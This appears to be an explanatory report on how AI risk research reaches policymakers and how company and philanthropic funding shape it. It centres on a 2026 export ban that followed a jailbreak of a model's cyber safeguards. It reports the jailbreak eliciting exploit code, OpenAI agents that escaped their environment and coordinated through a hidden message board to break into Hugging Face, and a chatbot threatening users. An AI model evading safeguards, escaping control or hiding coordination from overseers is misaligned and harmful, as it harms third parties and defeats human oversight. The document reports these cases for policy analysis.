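# How research on AI risks and their mitigation informs policy, and what happens when interested parties produce or fund it

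## What AI risk research is and what policymakers want from it

AI risk researchers study what harm AI systems can do, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Governments rely on this research to write laws about AI, to decide which systems those laws should cover, and sometimes to decide whether a company may release a new model. AI companies do much of the research because they hold the models. Much of the rest depends on money or access from people with an interest in the result.

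A US decision of June 2026 shows what officials need from such research. On 9 June Anthropic, one of the frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable general-purpose models), released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later the government issued an export control that barred foreign nationals from using either, inside or outside the US. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

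According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Suppose an official has that report and must decide whether the model stays available. The official needs to know what an attacker could do with the model after getting past the safeguards, and how much of that the attacker could do anyway with other tools. It also matters whether the jailbreak opens up one narrow behaviour or a whole class of them, how hard it is to find, whether the company can fix it, and who would check the fix. Someone also has to consider what customers and network defenders lose while the model is offline.

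The argument in June was mostly about what policy researchers call marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Anthropic ran the exploit task on at least eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, and every one produced the same demonstration. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and likewise found no risk that other public models lacked. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

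Officials also had no standard for grading jailbreaks, because the industry had not agreed on one. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft criteria are how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. The government cleared Mythos for a limited set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new safeguard.

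### Risk research and mitigation research

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a clear example of risk research. The institute is a government body, and an evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The institute's staff built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over fully, which they estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. But no defenders were watching the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems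 once it had access to the network, and did not determine how it would perform against well-defended ones.

Mitigation research studies how well measures to reduce a risk work and what drawbacks they have. These measures can be safeguards in a model, company practices or legal duties. For example, Anthropic has worked on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the main model from answering when a request looks like part of a cyberattack. Designers must choose how readily the classifiers should block requests. For Fable, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the classifiers would still have gained nothing dangerous. As a result, legitimate users have more of their requests refused.

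Besides cyberattacks, researchers study emotional reliance on chatbots, the loss of human skills, manipulation and other harms. They have much better evidence on some of these subjects than on others. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They describe a field that relies on benchmarks and simulations and seldom collects data from people, partly because time, funding and participants are scarce. Officials will therefore often get better answers about what a model can do in a test than about how it affects its users.

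### Who produces it and who uses it

Research teams at AI companies see a model first and can assign many people to it. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. Universities also produce much of the research. About 71% of the researchers in the survey by Bo and colleagues worked in academia, though the survey recruited mainly through one conference, so the figure may not represent the whole field. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the company that test its models or review its safety claims. Some are non-profits, such as METR in California, and a few have placed evaluators inside a company with access close to an employee's. Government AI institutes do similar testing. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department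 of Commerce.

Policymakers use AI risk research in different ways. Legislators need findings general enough to apply to future models, while a regulator may need a judgment on one model within days. Standards bodies turn findings into definitions and repeatable test procedures. Courts weigh the evidence when somebody challenges a decision, as Anthropic did after the Pentagon designated it a security risk. Regulators improvise when legislators have not yet acted. In June, Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of a bipartisan AI bill, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models, with no law or process behind it.

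### Four jobs for policy

Policymakers want research to identify problems, supply workable measures, set thresholds and check compliance.

One example of identifying a problem is Anthropic's warning to officials in the spring of 2026 that its model Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws, and that criminals could use this ability for attacks. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that governments wanted someone other than the developer to confirm this. The UK institute was well placed to do so because it had run the same kinds of test on AI models since 2023 and could compare the results directly.

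When officials know of a problem but have no remedy, they must choose between a ban and doing nothing. In June the workable remedy was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to catch the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic reports that it stops that technique in over 99% of cases. It also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often than the old classifier did. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress".

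A threshold is the point at which a duty or a review begins. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may volunteer such models for government testing for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and the order says this must not be read as a mandatory licence. Research can measure a model's abilities, but the choice of threshold, and of what should follow from crossing it, also depends on how much delay a government will accept. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed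 the signing over worries about American competitiveness and then cut the testing window from the first draft's 90 days to 30. Outsiders have had little chance to judge the result, because the testing framework, which officials finalised in August, was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

Checking compliance means finding out whether a company has done what it promised or what the law requires. For example, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the June fix. Anthropic, the company under test, said in its own announcement that the researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

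### How officials use a finding

Carol Weiss, an American scholar who spent years studying how government uses social science, argued in 1977 that officials turn to research more to understand a problem than to find its solution. Conaway, who recommends the article to educators, adds that this looser kind of use is probably far more common than the direct kind. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, draw on Weiss and criticise the idea that an official has a question, looks up the research and then decides as too rational and too linear.

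Three terms have become standard in discussions of Weiss's work. In instrumental use, a finding decides a choice. *Climbing the Ladder* (Landry) gives a strict version, in which a single study leads people to a decision they would not have made otherwise. In conceptual use, a finding changes how people see a problem without dictating what they do about it. In symbolic use, officials cite a finding to support a choice they have already made on other grounds. They can also use unfinished research this way, by citing it as a reason to wait. These three terms are a simplification, since Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, listed seven ways of thinking about research use. Landry credits other scholars with including conceptual and symbolic use in measures of research use.

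The executive order looks like conceptual use. In its opening section, the administration takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers, yet the order was its first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes. No single study called for that policy. The change probably came about because officials had spent two months hearing about Mythos and had come to think of a capable model as a possible weapon against computer networks. The order's benchmarks cover only cyber abilities.

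The ban on Fable and Mythos is harder to classify. By Weiss's distinction, officials used Amazon's report instrumentally if they would have left the models alone without it. Critics suspected that the report was a pretext. Stamos told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban, and the administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models. Officials also cleared Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, several days before Fable, which fits that suspicion, although Mythos went only to approved defenders and Fable was for everyone. The best evidence for instrumental use is that the ban ended once Anthropic had blocked the specific technique in the report. But Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to assign staff to the government's priorities, so the fix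 may not be why the ban ended.

### Stakes

A stake is anything a person or organisation stands to gain or lose depending on what AI risk research finds or what policymakers do with it.

- Companies earn revenue from the models under study. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and it was preparing to list its shares when the ban came. The risk that the government might switch its models off again could get in the way of the listing, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out.
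- Investors own shares in those companies. Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a host of its models, a double role that Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) put in its headline.
- Donors who pay for research may have holdings in AI companies as well, and they may have firm convictions about how dangerous AI is. Bo and colleagues cite critics who think that AI safety's ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good, have made the field too uniform in outlook.
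- Governments have industrial and military aims. The June order names "global AI dominance" as a goal beside national security, and a Commerce Department spokesman described the partial clearance of Mythos in much the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). Trump has also floated the idea of public ownership of part of the leading AI companies, which would make the government an investor too.
- Evaluators need access to models. In September 2026 the White House wanted new OpenAI and Anthropic models to go through US review before the UK institute tested them, "because they're American companies", as Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported. It dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).
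- Academics need computing power, which the companies have in quantity. Even governments accept it from them: Anthropic's promises in June included a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

An interested party may have reasons to understate a risk or to overstate it. A company has a reason to play down a danger that might keep its product off the market. It can also gain by exaggerating one, since calling a model too dangerous for general release suggests that the model is very capable, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington, announced a cyber weapon and "got everyone really worried". Donors and researchers who have built their work around a danger have reasons to find it serious. An evaluator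 who hopes to be invited to test a company's next model has a reason to be lenient. A government may also be lenient towards its own industry while warning about a rival country's.

Amazon's case shows how hard it is to predict a company's behaviour from its financial interests. As an investor in Anthropic, it stood to lose from bad news about Fable. Yet its researchers found the jailbreak, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who took concerns about Anthropic's models to senior officials, according to a source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Amazon also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. An observer could have attributed whatever the company did to self-interest, which is a good reason not to rely on such explanations.

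So a stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't prove it false. Researchers in other fields have measured a funding effect, meaning that sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than other studies do, but an official cannot tell from that pattern which particular study is wrong. Anthropic stood to gain from the alarm over Mythos Preview, yet the UK institute's tests supported much of it, and Sacks granted that there was "some truth to it". In June the company had the opposite interest, in calling Amazon's finding minor, and Stamos, from outside the company, agreed that it was. Anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could rerun Anthropic's comparison, and an official would learn more from the result than from a list of who owns shares in whom.

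## Who pays for the research, and what gets studied and published

An official can rerun a test only if someone paid for the original and published it. In AI risk research, the funder is usually an AI company, a foundation funded by a technology fortune, or a government body with a much smaller budget. All three choose which questions to fund, and the companies also choose which of their own results to publish.

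### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Its staff look for projects and recommend them to donors, mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple give through Good Ventures, a foundation with no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

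Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. These figures cover security and the recruitment and training of new people as well as technical research, and some of the largest commitments run over two or three years. Most of the 2026 money comes from Good Ventures, which is expected to provide about $1 billion in AI grants, with more from dozens of smaller funders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient recruiting post.

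The biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Coefficient's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that may be working against their operators. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, is to get $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four.

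A few people have a lot of say over what the field studies because so much of the money is in one place. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Staff also look for founders to start organisations that the staff think should exist, so they influence which proposals get made as well as which get funded.

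Good Ventures makes the final decisions about how its money is spent. It has stopped funding a few smaller causes, which had made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. For a while it also would not fund work on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, so researchers on that question had to look for funding elsewhere, even if Coefficient's staff liked their proposals.

Coefficient knows that this is a weakness. In a post of October 2025 it conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots, as recounted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. (Transformer covers AI policy, and Coefficient is its main funder, which it discloses.)

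Most of the other new donors made their money in AI. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company has separately committed 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund (Associated Press, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026). Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large part of OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. Nobody knows yet how much of this money will go to risk research. The foundation also funds work on diseases, and many of Anthropic's staff may prefer to give to global health or animal welfare.

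TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises the concern that if scrutiny of AI companies is funded by shares in those companies, a fall in share prices would reduce that funding, perhaps just when the companies start cutting corners to survive. So far the exposure is limited, because most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. This exposure will grow if the new donors keep their promises.

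### Governments and companies

Public programmes are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, the best-funded government AI institute, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. It also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme for outside researchers that started in July 2025 with £15 million. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the first backers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so a researcher with a grant from this government programme may be receiving an AI company's money.

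In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, also put just over $10 million into a joint AI Safety Fund for independent researchers. Coefficient's staff now commit more than that in an average week.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the American and British government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He thinks philanthropy should pay for technical expertise until governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it has trained. He also said Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

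The companies' spending on their own risk research is hard to measure. They usually count it within general research and development, and much of the cost is computing power and staff time that product teams also want. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024, just after the team broke up, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that it had never received anything close to that share, according to people familiar with its work. Nobody outside the company could have checked whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

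### Company money at academic conferences

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) examines how much company money reaches academic AI research. Its dataset covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, along with about 1.8 million citations made by these papers and 2.3 million citations to them. The researchers took funders' names mainly from the papers' acknowledgements and classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. Of 78,333 names, 3,136 were industry funders.

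Industry funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Over the last five years of the data, public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers, and roughly 39% listed no funder.

The industry-funded papers had influence far out of proportion to their number. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of them met the study's standard for high citation, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of papers with no funder. They also cited newer work and tended to cite one another, though this last difference was only 2% in the study.

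Officials can draw only limited conclusions from these numbers. A company that funds the best-known groups, or gives them more computing power, will end up with well-cited papers even if it never influences a conclusion. Company employees often acknowledge no funder in their own papers, so a count based on acknowledgements would probably treat those papers as unfunded. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their funding data as a lower bound for this sort of reason. Their database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences. The data stop in 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released, and cover AI research of every kind.

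Still, the citation gap matters for policy, because an official's adviser who reads the most cited papers will see company-funded work more often than its 10% share would suggest. Company ties also seem common in research on AI's social effects. An earlier study, which Gnewuch and Ruas cite, found that 59% of papers on ethical and societal questions in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. That figure does not measure whether such ties change a paper's results.

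### Topics that get less attention

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares safety research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with safety research from six American universities. It covers 9,439 of their papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178, about one in eight, dealt with safety and reliability.

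Company researchers wrote increasingly about work done before a model's release, especially alignment and testing, and less about problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias. The study found large gaps in research on uses in healthcare and finance, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, false statements by models, and copyright. Users, patients or publishers could sue a company over several of these, which could give companies a reason not to study them.

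But limited resources may also explain the gaps. Studies of users take time, money and participants that researchers seldom have, and a study of dependence on a chatbot also needs the company's records of conversations. Benchmarks are cheaper, but even those meant to capture harm can miss it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a review which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly measured a model's general capability.

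Coefficient, the biggest donor, may not fill the gap. Its largest AI safety grants of 2026 went to alignment, control of models and the tracking of AI progress, which overlap with what the companies already study. That may well be the right choice if the worst dangers come from very capable future systems, as Coefficient's staff believe. But an official who has to write a rule on chatbots for teenagers this year will have less research to draw on.

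Strauss and colleagues recommend that companies give outside researchers access to data on how people use their models. Their count covers only published papers, so company staff may have studied a topic missing from it without publishing the results, or may never have studied it.

### Research inside companies

Studying some questions about an AI model requires access that only the company developing it has or can grant. The company's staff see the model first, and they can examine how training changed it and compare versions with and without a safeguard. They also hold the logs of what users ask and what the model answers, and they are the first to learn when something goes wrong.

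In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. OpenAI brought in Redwood and the evaluator METR to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked with two METR researchers on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to TNW. The three then published a joint report. Without OpenAI's invitation, they could have described the damage at Hugging Face but could hardly have found out how the agents planned it.

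In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem, and no law required it to report on the cause. Casper and colleagues complain that it never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind the behaviour, which other developers could have learned from. They suggest that such a report was not in Microsoft's public relations interest.

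### Who decides what a company publishes

Every company reviews its researchers' papers before release to protect trade secrets and users' privacy and to catch mistakes. But review can also lead to selective reporting, where managers release or hold back a paper depending on its findings. Staff at three frontier AI companies have made accusations of this kind.

In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times (*DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*) that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic now had to wait six months, and staff needed more approvals. One current employee said that the company had stopped research showing its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals, especially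 OpenAI's GPT-4. By the same account, it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publication might have looked like retaliation against a competitor.

Google DeepMind answered that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said that it routinely publishes them after giving the affected developer time to fix the flaw. The six-month wait is a familiar kind of commercial secrecy and probably does officials little harm. The claim that the company held back a safety comparison should matter much more to them, but the article's only source for it was one unnamed employee.

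The dispute at OpenAI was about research on jobs and the economy. In *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (Wired, December 2025), Maxwell Zeff reported that the company had become reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do, citing four people familiar with the matter. He also reported that at least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

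Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects but also had to work on solutions, because it was releasing the technology. A spokesperson said that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. Cunningham's complaint carries weight because it came from a named member of the team. But it describes pressure on a research programme, and outsiders can't point to a particular result that OpenAI suppressed.

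The accusations against Meta are more specific, but they concern social media and virtual reality, not its AI models. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Jeff Horwitz, Reuters, November 2025) describes a 2020 project called Mercury, in which Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. Those people then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to filings by American school districts suing Meta, the company ended the project and did not publish the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

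The objection is plausible, because people who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so, and after years of bad press about social media they may expect to feel better. But the company could have published the result with that caveat and let other researchers run a better experiment. Two months earlier, former Meta researchers had told US senators that the company's lawyers interfered with studies of children's safety in virtual reality. Meta rejected this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, from its virtual reality division since 2022. The number of approved studies doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show how many studies Meta refused or stopped, or what those studies had begun to find.

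A company may also have a good reason not to publish a finding. In December 2026 the two companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Their models had helped find weaknesses in methods that protect data, and the companies had told the US government about them. They restricted access to the details and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping users develop new attacks. If they had published everything immediately, attackers could have used the results before anyone replaced the vulnerable systems.

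Secrecy here also means that people who haven't seen the details have to take the companies' word that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, saying that others will make the same discoveries. One way to tell this kind of secrecy from selective reporting is to ask who gets the finding instead of the public. The government received the cryptography finding and could act on it, but according to the accusers, nobody outside the company received the findings in the Google DeepMind and Meta cases.

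### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety groups, led the round, which raised $124 million according to the EA Forum's page on the company. Moskovitz later attended Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

He and Tuna no longer own the shares personally. They moved them to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from a sale, their spokesman told the New York Times (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). The spokesman would not name the non-profit. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars.

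The non-profit could be Good Ventures, but the public record doesn't show that. The foundation had assets of $7.94 billion in 2024, before the transfer, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. While the non-profit remains publicly unnamed, outsiders can't look up who controls the shares, when they may be sold or what the proceeds will pay for.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list their close relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and a colleague may have to take over an investigation. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The public summary of the policy has no rule about what the donors own.

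Some of the ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has joined the company (Fortune, 2025). He led the work on the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which recommends that outside bodies review companies' safety claims. He has also written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might conduct these reviews.

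Other foundations also hold shares in Anthropic. Omidyar Network and the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations together bought just under 50,000 when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake. Omidyar Network presented the purchase as support for the safe development of AI.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the bluntest charge of bias, arguing that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and staff move between all of them. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity had a name like "Carboniferous Giving". Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some donors have put their shares into charities, and answers that individual intentions don't matter much because the public has to be able to trust the whole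 arrangement.

Holly Elmore runs the American branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Elmore accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund PauseAI because it serves Anthropic's interests.

Defenders of the donors can point out that, according to Transformer, Open Philanthropy was paying for AI safety work before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the shares can't explain why it took up the subject. Moskovitz has also said things that a person protecting an investment would avoid. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the New York Times quoted him as saying that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing".

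Their other reply is that the donors don't control what researchers write. Grantees can put this in their own rules. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, an evaluator, bars money that would give a funder editorial control or put a line of research off limits. Transluce also publishes how much it gets from people at AI companies. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. METR is stricter and takes nothing from AI companies or their executives. When Transformer asked in early 2026, Epoch AI accepted money from large AI companies, and three other safety non-profits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on donations from those companies' staff.

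These replies deal well with the charge that donors pay for convenient results, but less well with the charge that donors influence research by choosing whom to fund. A donor who never edits a report still decides which groups can afford to write one, and the groups know what the donor cares about. This influence is hard to judge from outside. Coefficient may have turned PauseAI down to protect Anthropic, or because its staff think public campaigns for a pause do little good, and outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone.

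Moskovitz and Tuna's beliefs are probably a stronger source of bias than their stake in Anthropic. They thought advanced AI might be extremely dangerous before they had that stake, and they have since given up any personal profit from it. If their beliefs tilt the research they fund, they will tilt it towards catastrophic risks, so officials should be as alert to exaggeration in that research as to leniency.

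Anthropic's employees are in a different position, since their salaries and savings depend on the company. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doesn't predict that they will act as a bloc, and acknowledges that drug company employees often donate to critics of their industry. But it argues that people who share an employer, friends, advisers and a financial interest may still favour the same groups, and that this would be enough to shape the field. The essay presents this as a testable prediction. The best evidence will be whether groups that criticise Anthropic get a share of the money after the spring of 2027, since many of the employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until then.

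## How a sponsor's interest can change what the evidence shows

Medicine has the best evidence on how funding by an interested party affects findings. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies favoured the sponsor's product more often, a pattern called the funding effect. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the two groups.

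| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 out of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, the first ratio implies that about 64 out of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence for that ratio as moderate in quality, and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval is too wide to show whether sponsorship matters there. The medical evidence is therefore weakest on whether sponsored studies understate harm, the question closest to AI risk research.

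Sponsored studies did no worse on most of the usual checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. Part of the funding effect may be innocent, because companies tend to pay for trials of products they expect to work. But that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less well than those of other studies did. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks don't detect. Those checks assess one published study at a time, so they miss a lot of what a sponsor can do.

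### Choices within a study

A sponsor can influence a study before there is any result to hide, starting with the choice of question. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) gives the example of Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist supported by the American tobacco industry who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His research was sound, and the industry valued it because it gave people something other than cigarettes to blame.

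Researchers then choose a comparison. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) lists unsuitable comparison drugs and doses among the biases that quality checks can miss. A new drug looks good when compared with too small a dose of the old one. Similarly, a safeguard looks better when compared with no safeguard than with a simple word filter. The June dispute over marginal risk was also about the choice of comparison, in that case what to compare Fable with.

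The choice of outcome measure can also change the result. A company could test a safeguard by counting how many harmful requests from a fixed list it blocks, or by paying skilled people to spend a month trying to get past it. The fixed list is cheaper and will usually make the safeguard look more effective.

Finally, researchers have to decide how to describe the result. The UK AI Security Institute could have described Mythos Preview as the first model to take over a whole simulated network, or as a model that failed in 7 out of 10 attempts on a network nobody was defending. Both descriptions are true, but an official who read only one would get the wrong idea.

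Opinion articles leave even more room for a sponsor's interest to shape the conclusions. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors’ Positions on Harms of Varenicline* examined articles about a drug that helps people stop smoking. Among articles with industry funding or authors who had ties to drug companies, 84% were positive about the drug's role, compared with 39% of the others. Companies may have sought out doctors who already liked the drug, so the difference doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind.

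### One success out of 20

Now suppose that every study is well designed and the sponsor only chooses which to publish. A company has a safeguard that does nothing. Its researchers run 20 separate studies, and each has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

or 64%. The company publishes one success and says nothing about the rest.

An official reads it. Beforehand, the official thought there was a 20% chance that the safeguard worked. A study of this kind detects a working safeguard 80% of the time, a figure that statisticians call its power. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives

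(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.80

The numerator is the probability that the safeguard works and the study shows a benefit. The denominator adds the probability that the safeguard does nothing and the study shows a benefit anyway. The official is now 80% confident that the safeguard works, although it does nothing.

Another official reads the same study but knows that it is the best of 20. If the safeguard works, at least one success in 20 was practically certain. If it doesn't, the chance was still 64%. So this official's belief should be

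(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.64) = 0.28

or 28%, which is barely higher than before. This official still doesn't know how the other 19 studies came out. If the company admitted that they had all failed, the official should drop the idea altogether, because a working safeguard would have succeeded in about 16 of the 20.

The sponsor doesn't need as many as 20 studies to mislead people:

| Studies run | Chance that a useless safeguard succeeds at least once | What a reader who knows the number should believe |
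|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 38% |
| 20 | 64% | 28% |

These figures assume that the studies are independent. Tests of one model with similar prompts are likely to have the same errors, which makes a lucky success somewhat less likely but also means that a similar test may repeat an error.

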